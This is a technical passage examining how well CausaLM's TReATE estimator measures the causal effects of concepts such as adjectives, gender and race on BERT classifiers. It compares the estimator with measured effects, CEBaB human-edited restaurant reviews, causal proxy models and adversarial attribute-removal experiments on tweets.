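where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if text $i$ has the label $k$ and 0 otherwise. The average probability of joy then equals the share of joyful sentences in the training data, whichever encoder supplies the vectors. On a test set with the same mix of emotions, both classifiers would therefore have nearly the same average output. The definition would give a value close to zero even if the original classifier depended heavily on gender. The estimator avoids this problem by comparing the classifiers text by text.

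Feder and colleagues calculate the ground-truth effect in the same order as the estimator. They run the original classifier on a text and its counterfactual, add up the absolute differences, and average the sums over all pairs:

$$\text{ATE}_{gt} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\big\|z(x_{i,C=1}) - z(x_{i,C=0})\big\|_1$$

TReATE and the ground-truth effect are therefore on the same scale, but CONEXP is not, because it has no pairs of predictions and has to average predictions before comparing them. For example, changing a man to a woman might raise a two-label classifier's probability of joy by 0.2 in half of the sentences and lower it by 0.2 in the other half. The ground-truth effect would then be 0.4, but CONEXP would be zero even if gender were unrelated to everything else in the data.

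Feder and colleagues exclude another baseline, TPR-GAP, from direct comparison on similar grounds. TPR-GAP measures how often the classifier is right on texts with and without the concept, and they note that accuracy and probability are different quantities. They still list CONEXP beside the ground-truth effect.

Abraham and colleagues keep the signs when they apply CausaLM to restaurant reviews and define the effect on a text as $z'(x) - z(x)$. For the sentence about Sara, this gives (−0.06, +0.03, +0.03), where the negative sign means that removing gender made joy less likely.

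### Removing a concept and changing its value

TReATE measures the effect of erasing a concept, while the ground-truth effect for gender is the effect of swapping it. The two can differ even if the encoder has forgotten gender perfectly. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives joy a probability of 0.6 in a sentence about a woman and 0.4 in the same sentence about a man. Without information about gender, it gives joy a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Changing the woman to a man shifts the probability of each label by 0.2, so the swap effect, summed over the two labels, is 0.4. Removing gender shifts each by 0.1, so the erasure effect is 0.2.

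Feder and colleagues draw this distinction in their definitions. The causal concept effect describes a change in a concept's value, such as a person's hair going from blond to black. They want the effect of a concept's presence instead, so they introduce a second way of producing texts, $g^{C_0}$, which uses all the other concepts as before but works as if $C_0$ had never existed. Comparing its texts $X'$ with ordinary texts $X$ gives what they call the example-based average treatment effect:

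$$\text{EATE} = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{g^{C_0}}[z(X')] - \mathbb{E}_g[z(X)]\,\big\|_1$$

They never calculated this quantity, because they had no generator that could write such texts. TReATE uses the vectors from BERT-CF in place of the missing texts.

For adjectives, the estimate and the ground truth match in this respect, because the counterfactual reviews contain no adjectives and BERT-CF is supposed to represent a review as if it had none. Gender is harder to remove from an English sentence with "he" or "she" in it, so the counterfactual sentences for gender replace one value with the other. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only compare representations with and without a concept and can't switch the concept's value. They argue that the results for gender and race were good anyway, but they call the mismatch "a limitation of our framework" and leave it to future work.

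The relationship between the two effects is simple enough to work out. Let $z_w$ and $z_m$ be the original classifier's outputs on the female and male versions of a sentence, and $e$ the output after erasure, which is the same for both. Whatever $e$ is,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|z_w - e\|_1 + \|z_m - e\|_1\big) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_w - z_m\|_1$$

The two sides are equal whenever each probability in $e$ lies between the corresponding probabilities for the woman and the man. If the original classifier gives (0.85, 0.09, 0.06) for Dan, the swap effect is 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.14. The output after erasure is (0.86, 0.08, 0.06) for both people, so the erasure effect is 0.12 for Sara and 0.02 for Dan, which averages to 0.07, half the swap effect.

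When one gender is more common, even half is too much to expect. Suppose that a share $q$ of otherwise identical sentences are about women. A well-trained classifier that can't see gender will predict the weighted average of the outputs for women and men, $e = q\,z_w + (1-q)\,z_m$. The average erasure effect is then

$$q(1-q)\|z_w - z_m\|_1 + (1-q)q\,\|z_w - z_m\|_1 = 2q(1-q)\,\|z_w - z_m\|_1$$

This is half the swap effect when $q = 0.5$, but only 18 per cent of it when $q = 0.9$, so perfect forgetting would then give an estimate of 0.07 for a swap effect of 0.4. The estimate is so small because most of the sentences are about women, and for them the weighted average is already close to the original prediction. The shortfall is therefore greatest when a concept and a label occur together most often, which is also when relying on the concept would most help a classifier predict the label.

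Abraham and colleagues measured the difference on real restaurant reviews. They paid editors to either reverse a review's verdict on one aspect of the restaurant or remove all mention of that aspect. The table shows the average change in the star rating predicted by a BERT classifier, over five training runs.

| Aspect | From bad to good | From bad to not mentioned | From good to not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
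| Food | +1.90 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.89 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.79 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.44 | −0.23 |

Removing a comment about the food changed the rating about half as much as reversing it. For service, removing a complaint had twice the effect of removing praise, so the effect of removing service comments depends on how many reviews contain complaints. Abraham and colleagues conclude that CausaLM can estimate effects well only when a concept changes to "not mentioned", because its encoder learns only to remove a concept.

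In balanced data, perfectly forgetting gender with no side effects should therefore give an estimate of about half the full swap effect. Feder and colleagues measured a swap effect of 0.086 but obtained an estimate of 0.125, so something besides the removal of gender must have moved the predictions.

### What the second classifier adds

Feder and colleagues find the ground-truth effect by running one classifier on two texts, but they compute TReATE by running two classifiers on the same text. Every difference between the two classifiers therefore counts as an effect of the concept, even if the difference is unrelated to the concept.

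One such difference arises when the second classifier relies on substitutes for the missing concept. Feder and colleagues added 13 filler sentences to the gender data so that classifiers could not simply memorise emotion words. For each emotion, three of the fillers are five times as likely to appear as each of the other ten. In the most biased version of the data, gender is also a clue to joy. A classifier without the gender clue may put more weight on the fillers.

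For example, suppose the original classifier gives joy a probability of 0.92 for Sara, and removing gender alone would lower it to 0.88. With two labels, "joy" and "not joy", the erasure effect is 0.08. If the sentence comes with a filler that often accompanies joy, the retrained classifier might give 0.91, which would lower the estimate to 0.02. If the filler usually accompanies sadness, the classifier might give 0.80, which would raise the estimate to 0.24. Both estimates combine the effect of removing gender with the effect of the classifier's new reliance on fillers.

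In the extreme case, another feature carries the same information as the treated concept. The retrained classifier can then reproduce all the old predictions, and TReATE is zero however much the original classifier relied on the concept. That is the right answer if the question is how the predictions would differ had the classifier never had access to gender, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the existing classifier does with gender.

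Training also adds noise. The second classifier learns from the vectors of an encoder that has had another round of fine-tuning, with its own random choice of hidden words and order of batches. The classifier layers also start from random weights and use dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the inputs at each step. If the encoders stay fixed at this stage, most of the noise probably comes from the fine-tuning, because a single layer trained for long enough on the same vectors makes similar predictions from almost any starting weights.

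Much of this noise would cancel out in an average of signed differences. Absolute values prevent that, because a random increase of 0.03 and a random decrease of 0.03 both count as changes. Suppose chance shifts the second classifier's probability of joy in each text by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03. If there are two labels and erasure has the same effect in every text, the expected estimates are as follows.

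| True erasure effect | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.048 |
| 0.02 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 0.102 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

Noise hardly affects the estimate of a large effect, but it makes an effect of zero look like 0.048. Testing on more texts would only narrow the confidence interval around that value. With 6,750 texts, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.047 to 0.049, which would seem to rule out zero even though the encoder has lost no information.

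Feder and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals this way, from the spread of the effect across texts. They list a single random seed, so their intervals don't measure how much the estimate would change if they trained the models again. In the balanced race data, they estimated an effect of 0.046, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.054, while the measured effect was 0.014. Noise of the size in the table could produce this gap, though there are other possible causes.

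Abraham and colleagues average all their results over five seeds. The measured effects in their restaurant data varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.04 stars. That stability doesn't carry over to TReATE, which compares outputs from two training runs. A measured effect compares two outputs of the same trained classifier, so the peculiarities of its training run largely cancel out.

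Abraham and colleagues also suspect that explanation methods work better when they stay close to the original model. They contrast CausaLM, which trains an entirely new model, with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a concept by projecting the original encoder's vectors. Projection avoids the noise of a second round of fine-tuning, but if it also removes other information, it can still change predictions for reasons unrelated to the concept.

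### The plain fine-tuned encoder as a placebo

Drug trials give some patients a pill without the active ingredient, to find out how much they would improve anyway. BERT-MLM, which has had the extra training but no adversary, can serve the same purpose. Feder and colleagues define the corresponding estimate by replacing BERT-CF with BERT-MLM:

$$\text{TReATE}(O, MLM) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\big\|z_{O}(x_i) - z_{MLM}(x_i)\big\|_1$$

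If the estimate with BERT-CF is 0.12 and the placebo value is 0.03, most of the 0.12 must come from something other than ordinary retraining. If the placebo value is 0.11, the estimate is hardly evidence of any effect. But subtracting the placebo value from the estimate would be wrong. In the table above, the floor is 0.048, but noise adds almost nothing to an estimate of 0.200, so subtracting the floor would turn a correct result into 0.152. Squared differences would be easier to correct, because noise unrelated to the effect adds the same amount to their average at every effect size.

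Feder and colleagues write that they calculate TReATE(O, MLM) to evaluate the counterfactual training directly, but their results tables and appendices give no values for it. In a footnote, they mention three other calculations with BERT-MLM, including TReATE(MLM, CF), which compares the plain fine-tuned encoder with the counterfactual one. They describe the results as very similar but give no figures.

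That similarity doesn't determine the placebo value. Suppose the classifiers on BERT-O, BERT-MLM and BERT-CF give the outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for some text. Each pair of outputs differs by a total of 0.2, so replacing BERT-O with BERT-MLM leaves the estimate unchanged, but the placebo value is as large as the estimate. The similar accuracies of BERT-O and BERT-MLM don't determine the placebo value either, because two classifiers can be right equally often and still give different probabilities for the same text.

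The topic experiments offer some indirect evidence. The film topic is almost absent from kitchen reviews, so forgetting it should hardly matter there. But in the balanced data, Feder and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.147 on kitchen reviews, compared with 0.207 on film reviews. Retraining may account for much of the 0.147. The encoder may also have lost information about the word "bad", which belongs to the film topic but is just as useful in a review of a toaster. For the book topic, the estimate on electronics reviews was only 0.034, so the noise can't have been large in every experiment.

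Feder and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can calculate the missing values. Even a low placebo value would leave some explanations open, because BERT-MLM still contains information about gender, so its classifier doesn't need substitutes, and its training involves no gradient reversal that could damage other concepts. An encoder trained against randomly shuffled gender labels would be a closer placebo for that damage, since its training would include gradient reversal without a real concept to forget.

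## How close the estimates come to the measured effect

Without placebo values, the best evidence on TReATE is a comparison with the ground-truth effect, which researchers can measure when they have counterfactual texts. Feder and colleagues made this comparison for three concepts (adjectives, gender and race), using three versions of the data for each. All nine estimates are within 0.04 of the measured effect, on a scale from 0 to 2. However, two of the measured effects were themselves smaller than 0.04, so an estimate of zero would also have been that close to them.

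### Reviews without adjectives and sentences with other names

The reviews come from two older collections, one of 8,000 product reviews and one of 50,000 film reviews. Reviews with more than three stars count as positive, and those with fewer than three as negative. Feder and colleagues describe a combined set of 10,000 reviews, but their training, development and test sets for adjectives total 58,000, the size of the two collections together. The adjective experiments therefore seem to have used every review, which would make 86 per cent of the reviews film reviews.

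Deleting the adjectives from a review can leave incomplete sentences. "The plot is dull", for example, becomes "The plot is". Feder and colleagues hoped the reviews would stay grammatical but accept that some do not. The measured effect therefore includes the classifier's response to broken sentences as well as to the missing adjectives.

The three versions of the data differ in how strongly the concept correlates with the label. The balanced version keeps all the reviews, and the correlation between a review's share of adjectives and its label is only 0.056. For the gentle version, Feder and colleagues ranked the reviews by their share of adjectives and discarded the negative reviews in the top half, which raised the correlation to 0.40. For the aggressive version, they also discarded the positive reviews in the bottom half, which raised it to 0.76. A classifier trained on the aggressive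 version can do well using only whether a review has many adjectives. They selected the test reviews in the same way, so the measured effects in the three versions come from different reviews as well as different classifiers.

The sentences for gender and race form the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad published its predecessor in 2018 to detect gender and racial bias. That corpus combines names and emotion words in 11 short templates. To make the emotion words harder to memorise, Feder and colleagues used 42 longer templates, added details such as places and family members, and included emotion words that fit more than one label. The median sentence grew from 6 words to 14.

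Switching the race changes only the name, so "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes "Nia feels excited as she walks to the gym". The program picks each new name at random from the relevant list, and the whole corpus has only 20 names. Some of the measured effect of race may therefore come from quirks of individual names.

In the balanced version, names are random and have almost no correlation with emotion. In the gentle version for gender, 90 per cent of the joyful sentences are about women, compared with half of the angry, sad and fearful ones, and the correlation is 0.07. In the aggressive version, the shares are 90 per cent and 10 per cent, and the correlation is 0.25. The versions for race follow the same design and have nearly the same correlations.

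### Nine estimates and nine measured effects

The table gives the measured effect, CausaLM's estimate, and the results of two other methods. CONEXP is the difference between group averages. INLP removes the concept by projecting BERT-O's vectors instead of training BERT-CF. Feder and colleagues did not run INLP for adjectives.

| Concept and version | Measured effect | TReATE | Error of TReATE | CONEXP | INLP |
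|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | −3% | 0.01 | |
| Adjectives, gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | −7% | 0.094 | |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | −5% | 0.126 | |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | +45% | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | +19% | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | +15% | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | +229% | 0.08 | 0.591 |
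| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | +48% | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | −4% | 0.19 | 0.650 |

The estimates for adjectives are the most accurate, with errors of at most 7 per cent. In this case, the estimate and the measurement refer to the same change. The close agreement is still surprising, because the adversary in this experiment did little to make the encoder ignore a visible adjective. Without the placebo value, we can't tell how much of the 0.385 comes from retraining.

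On race in the balanced version, the estimate is 0.046, which is 3.3 times the measured effect of 0.014. Guessing that race had no effect would have been closer, with an error of 0.014 instead of 0.032. Feder and colleagues still count this experiment as a success because the estimate is small when the true effect is close to zero. That is reasonable in absolute terms, since an estimate of 0.046 means that about 2 percentage points of probability moved between the emotions, and an auditor may not care about a change of that size. But an auditor can't use such an estimate to find out whether the classifier uses race at all.

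TReATE was too high for the five smallest effects and too low for the four largest. Noise from training a second classifier would contribute to this pattern, because it raises small estimates the most. Sampling error can't explain most of the gaps, because the confidence intervals for the estimate and the measured effect don't overlap in six of the nine experiments, including all three for gender.

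The estimates rank the effects better than they measure their size. They put all nine in the right order except the two smallest, which are swapped. Those two are the effects of race in the balanced and gentle versions. From balanced to gentle, the measured effect almost doubled, from 0.014 to 0.027, while the estimate fell from 0.046 to 0.040. Someone monitoring the classifier with TReATE would have noticed the large effect in the aggressive version but missed this earlier increase.

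For race in the aggressive version, the estimate is 0.332 and the measured effect is 0.345. Clean removal alone can't explain this close match, because it should give at most half the effect of the switch, or about 0.17. Almost half of the estimate must therefore come from another source, such as lost information about other concepts, and the total is close to the measured value by coincidence.

Between the balanced and aggressive versions, the measured effect of race grew about 25-fold and that of gender less than threefold, even though the correlations were nearly identical for the two concepts. Feder and colleagues do not explain the difference. They used only one random seed, so another training run might give different values.

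### The two comparison methods

CONEXP's estimates were far too low for adjectives and for the aggressive versions of gender and race. For the smaller effects, CausaLM's advantage was modest. In the gentle version for race, for example, CONEXP was off by 0.017 and CausaLM's estimate, TReATE, by 0.013.

One of the CONEXP entries is probably a misprint. For race in the balanced version, the published paper gives an estimate of 0.08 with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.014, which has its limits in the wrong order and doesn't contain the estimate. The preprint by Feder and colleagues has the same figures. If the estimate were 0.008 and the interval ran from 0.002 to 0.014, the estimate would lie at the interval's midpoint. CONEXP would then be off by only 0.006, closer than TReATE in this experiment. But the paper's text says CONEXP overestimates this effect, which fits 0.08 and not 0.008.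 The TReATE interval for race in the gentle version also has its limits in the wrong order, but there they are only swapped.

INLP's estimates were much too high, reaching 0.591 for race in the balanced version. Feder and colleagues suggest this may be because INLP does nothing to preserve the control concepts, but that can't be the main reason here. The control concept is gender, and even switching a person's gender changed the classifier's output by only 0.086 in balanced data.

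The set-up of the comparison may explain more. The classifier on BERT-O receives the vectors for all the word pieces and the front marker. For INLP, Feder and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the front marker's projected vector alone, so the INLP estimate includes the effect of giving the second classifier less information about the sentence. INLP may also have removed information about emotion. Either way, the figures in the table are weak evidence that adversarial training removes a concept more cleanly than projection.

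TPR-GAP, which is based on how often the classifier is right, was 0.003 for gender in both the balanced and the aggressive version, although the measured effect more than doubled. TPR-GAP misses even large shifts in probability between labels if the most likely label stays the same.

### Topics without a ground truth

Feder and colleagues had no counterfactual texts for topics, so they could only check whether the estimates were plausible. They trained one encoder to forget the topic most typical of film reviews and another to forget the topic most typical of book reviews. They calculated TReATE for each of the five review categories. If the method works, the effect should be largest where the topic is most common.

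| Category | Film topic, average share | Film topic, TReATE | Book topic, average share | Book topic, TReATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 28.1% | 0.207 | 1.0% | 0.113 |
| DVDs | 22.5% | 0.185 | 1.4% | 0.113 |
| Books | 1.4% | 0.185 | 31.1% | 0.131 |
| Electronics | 0.3% | 0.140 | 1.0% | 0.034 |
| Kitchen | 0.2% | 0.147 | 0.7% | 0.085 |

These figures are for the balanced version. Feder and colleagues point out that each topic has its largest effect in its own category. But the film topic is 16 times as common in DVD reviews as in book reviews, and its estimated effect is the same in both. The book topic makes up almost a third of the average book review and about 1 per cent of a DVD review, yet its estimated effect is 0.131 in book reviews and 0.113 in DVD reviews. A review's category seems to affect the estimates less than something they have in common, such as retraining noise or the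 loss of general opinion words.

The aggressive version gives clearer results. The estimate for the film topic is 0.605 on film reviews and 0.267 on kitchen reviews, and the estimate for the book topic is 0.656 on book reviews and at most 0.181 elsewhere. But the check covers only the ranking of the categories, so estimates that were all twice the true effect would also pass.

In a second check, Feder and colleagues added another control topic when training the encoder to forget the film topic. If a confounder had influenced the first estimate, protecting it should lower the estimate. On film reviews, the estimate fell from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced version and from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle one, but barely changed in the aggressive version (0.605 and 0.607). The additional topic accounted for little of the estimate, but unprotected confounders could still account for more.

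### Restaurant reviews that people edited

Feder and colleagues ended their paper with a call for data that combines natural language with precise counterfactuals. Their own data sets each have only one of the two, because the template sentences are artificial and a program edited the reviews. Two of CausaLM's four developers, Amir Feder and Roi Reichart, then helped to answer that call with CEBaB, which provides one of the most critical tests of their method.

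Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 original reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. The 12,790 edited texts cost about $3,200 at 25 cents each, not counting the labels. Five workers labelled every text for its overall rating and for food, service, ambiance and noise. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value (positive, negative or not mentioned).

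Some edits still changed more than they should have. One pair of texts should differ only in whether the reviewer criticises the ambiance or doesn't mention it, but the first reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and has one star, while the second reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and has five. However, when two workers made the same edit to the same review, the ratings of their versions usually differed by at most one star.

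Abraham and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the star rating from 1,755 reviews, only one from each group of related texts. No classifier therefore saw a review together with its edited version, which could have taught it the effect of an aspect directly. They then tested how well each explanation method could predict the change in a classifier's output from a text $x$ to its edited version $x'$. With $z$ for the classifier's vector of probabilities, $e(x)$ for the change that the method predicts and $D$ for the set of pairs, the error is

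$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\text{Dist}\big(z(x')-z(x),\; e(x)\big)$$

For CausaLM, $e(x)$ is the output of the classifier on the counterfactual encoder minus the output of the classifier on the original encoder.

Abraham and colleagues used three distances. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two vectors of changes, so it depends on both their direction and their size. Cosine distance depends only on direction, and is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Normdiff is the difference between the vectors' lengths and ignores direction. Suppose there are three labels and an edit changes their probabilities by (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3). Three different predictions would have these errors.

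| Predicted change | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, +0.2) | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| (+0.4, −0.1, −0.3) | 1.02 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.51 | undefined | 0.51 |

The second prediction has the same length as the true change but points in the opposite direction. The third prediction is zero change, so its L2 and normdiff errors both equal the length of the true change.

This test is harder than the one Feder and colleagues used, because they compared averages, in which errors on individual texts can cancel out. Suppose removing the comment on the food changes the output by 0.4 for one review and by 0 for another. A method that predicts 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second gets the average right but both reviews wrong. Abraham and colleagues scored individual predictions because they think the most practical question is why a model produced a particular output.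 They did not score the averages, so a method could do badly on CEBaB and still estimate average effects well.

### CausaLM against a matched review

As a simple baseline, Abraham and colleagues looked for another review with the desired labels. To predict how the classifier's output would change if a rude waiter became friendly, they take another customer's review with friendly service and the same labels for food, ambiance and noise. They then subtract the classifier's output on the first review from its output on the second. This needs no new encoder or human edits, but it needs labels for all four aspects, which separate classifiers predict from the text.

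CausaLM did not beat this baseline on BERT. The table gives the errors (lower is better) for four types of classifier with five star ratings as labels, in the order L2, cosine, normdiff. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, GPT-2 is a language model from 2019, and the LSTM is an older kind of network. The random method predicts the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Classifier | CausaLM | Matched review | INLP | Random |
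|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 / 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 1.00 / 0.67 |
| RoBERTa | 0.90 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.84 / 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 1.00 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 1.00 / 0.52 |
| LSTM | 0.76 / 1.00 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 1.00 / 0.62 |

On the first three classifiers, CausaLM's predictions had roughly the right direction more often than random ones did, but its predictions of the size of the change were no more accurate than random guesses on any of the four classifiers. CONEXP, which predicts the same change for every review, also did better than CausaLM on BERT, with errors of 0.82, 0.72 and 0.62.

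Abraham and colleagues repeated the test with three labels and with two, bringing the total to 36 comparisons between CausaLM and matching. CausaLM had the lower error in only two, both for L2 on the LSTM. Those two results are not evidence of good explanations. With five labels, CausaLM's L2 and normdiff errors on the LSTM are both 0.76. The two distances can be equal only if a prediction points in exactly the right direction or is zero, and a cosine distance of 1.00 rules out the first. CausaLM must therefore have predicted almost no change for any review. It beat matching on L2 only because a matched review differs from the original in many ways besides the edited aspect, which adds noise to the prediction.

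With two labels, positive and negative, the gap was wider. The L2 error on BERT was 0.57 for CausaLM and 0.19 for matching.

### Possible reasons for the poor result

One possible reason is that CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. In 3,841 of the 9,768 pairs in CEBaB (39 per cent), the edit turns a positive comment on an aspect into a negative one, or the reverse. In the remaining pairs, only one of the two texts mentions the aspect. CausaLM fits these pairs only if the edit removes the comment, because its encoder can't add one.

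CausaLM also doesn't take the intended change as input. For a review with a rude waiter, it predicts the same effect whether the edit makes the waiter friendly or leaves him out. The two edits have effects of different sizes, so a single prediction can't be right for both. The baseline, by contrast, looks for a different review for each edit.

INLP has the same limitation, as it also removes concepts and receives no more information than CausaLM. On BERT, INLP also predicted the size of effects poorly, with a normdiff error of 0.73. But it predicted their direction better than CausaLM did, with a cosine distance of 0.59 compared with 0.78, and slightly better than matching did. The restriction to removal therefore can't explain why CausaLM did worse than INLP on direction.

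Abraham and colleagues suspect that INLP benefits from staying closer to the original model. The results on BERT and RoBERTa with five labels support this, but other results don't. On GPT-2, INLP's cosine distance was 1.00, no better than chance, while CausaLM's was 0.82. On BERT with two labels, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80.

The training set-up may have put CausaLM at a further disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight of forgetting, to 0.1 instead of 1 and trained the counterfactual encoders for three epochs instead of five. None of the methods used the edited training texts, which apparently left CausaLM with 1,755 reviews, compared with 37,120 in the original adjective experiment. The encoders may therefore have forgotten less. The appendix also describes CausaLM's classifiers as heads on frozen encoders, whereas the classifiers being explained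 came from ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder, and may have used the aspects differently.

Scoring the pairs that remove a comment separately from the pairs that reverse one would show how much each of these reasons matters. If CausaLM still did worse than matching on the removal pairs, its restriction to removing concepts would not fully explain the gap.

### Learning from counterfactual texts

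Soon afterwards, part of the CEBaB team tried the opposite approach. Where CausaLM avoids counterfactual texts, Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used them as training data. Their proxy is a copy of the classifier that learns two things: to give the same output as the original classifier on an unedited review, and to predict the original classifier's output on the edited version without seeing it. A special marker $t$, such as one for "food becomes negative", tells the proxy which edit to imagine. With $p$ for the proxy's output and CE for the cross-entropy, which penalises differences between two sets of probabilities, the loss for one pair is

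$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(z(x),\,p(x)\big) + 3\,\text{CE}\big(z(x'),\,p(x;t)\big)$$

After training, the proxy needs only the original review and the marker. The predicted effect is $p(x;t) - z(x)$. Unlike CausaLM, the proxy can therefore predict different effects for removing a comment and for reversing it.

A second version doesn't use the marker and instead reserves part of the representation for each aspect. In BERT's tenth layer, each of the four aspects gets 192 of the 768 numbers in the vector for [CLS], the token at the front of the input. To make the food negative, the program runs the proxy on any other review that criticises the food, then copies the 192 food numbers from that run into the run on the first review. Training then teaches the proxy to match the original classifier's output on the edited text. Without this part of the training, the L2 error on BERT rose from 0.45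 to 0.79.

Wu and colleagues trained the proxies on either 19,684 pairs from the human edits or 74,574 pairs of existing reviews that differ in the label for one aspect. The table compares the version with the marker with earlier results on BERT with five labels.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Best earlier result for each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
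| Proxy trained on matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The second row combines three methods because a different one was best for each distance. CausaLM did not have the best earlier score for any of the four classifier types.

The improvement seems to come from training on the classifier's response to each edit, not merely from having more data. When Wu and colleagues gave the human edits to S-Learner, an earlier method that predicts the classifier's output from the labels of the four aspects, its L2 error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The proxies trained on matched reviews also beat the earlier results, so the method doesn't depend on human writers, although it does better with them.

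Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, write the edited reviews and ran the original classifier on them. With human edits as examples in the prompt, the resulting estimates were nearly as accurate as those from the proxies, and sometimes more accurate. On the LSTM, the L2 error was 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the proxy with reserved numbers. About 4,000 texts cost $50, just over a cent each, while the human editors had received 25 cents per text. By 2022, writing the counterfactual text and measuring the classifier's response was cheap for restaurant reviews, and far more accurate than CausaLM had been on the same data.

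## Why a removed attribute can still be recovered

CausaLM treats BERT-CF's predictions as those of an encoder that has forgotten the treated concept. Two years before Feder and colleagues posted the method, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this kind of training makes an encoder forget. They trained an encoder on tweets until the adversary predicted the author's race at about chance level. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe, a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. The probe predicted race clearly better than chance.

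### Tweets, an adversary and a fresh probe

Elazar and Goldberg were concerned about automated decisions on credit, insurance and hiring, where race and gender should play no part. They knew of no public data on such decisions with the labels they needed, so they used tweets and two harmless tasks. A program first removed emojis and user names from the tweets. In the sentiment task, the classifier predicts whether a tweet originally contained positive or negative emojis. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet named another user.

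The race labels came from a collection of 59.2 million tweets, whose compilers had inferred the labels from each author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg used tweets in African American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for black and white authors, so "race" in this experiment largely reflects dialect. For gender and age, they used tweets by 436 people whose details annotators had looked up, partly on LinkedIn. They divided age into two groups, 18 to 34 and 35 or older.

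Each training set had 160,000 or 166,000 tweets, and each test set had 10,000. All the sets were balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time, and knowing an author's race didn't help to predict the sentiment. The encoder was an LSTM, which updates a vector of 300 numbers after each word of a text. A gradient reversal layer with $\lambda = 1$ connected the encoder to the adversary.

After 50 epochs of training on the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 per cent accuracy and the fresh probe with 56.0 per cent. (The paper's results table gives a gap of 5.0 points instead of 7.0, which would put the adversary at 51.0.) On 10,000 tweets, a probe that only guessed would rarely score above 51 per cent. The table shows the accuracy for each attribute in per cent, and the "direct training" column is for an encoder trained to predict the attribute.

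| Main task | Attribute | Direct training | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

For race in the sentiment task, adversarial training removed 59 per cent of the probe's advantage over guessing. For gender, it removed only 16 per cent, although the adversary's own accuracy was again close to 50 per cent. Removing race also reduced the accuracy of the sentiment classifier from 67.4 to 64.7 per cent.

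This design made the attribute harder for the probe to recover, because the probe was trained on the same tweets that the adversarial training was meant to remove it from. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe's accuracy for race rose to 59.7 per cent.

Elazar and Goldberg also trained encoders on data in which race and sentiment were correlated, with one group writing 80 per cent of the positive tweets and 20 per cent of the negative ones. They trained and tested the probe on balanced data so that it couldn't predict race well just by recognising sentiment. The probe's accuracy was 73.5 per cent without an adversary and 60.6 per cent with one, which is still higher than after adversarial training on balanced data.

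### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg tried enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, increasing $\lambda$, and training the encoder against several adversaries that started from different random weights. The probe always had 300 hidden units. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent, for race in the sentiment task and for the other two attributes in the mention task.

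| Training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| 500 units | 56.7 | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| 8,000 units | 57.1 | 55.4 | 59.8 |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| λ = 5 | Training failed | 56.5 | 53.2 |
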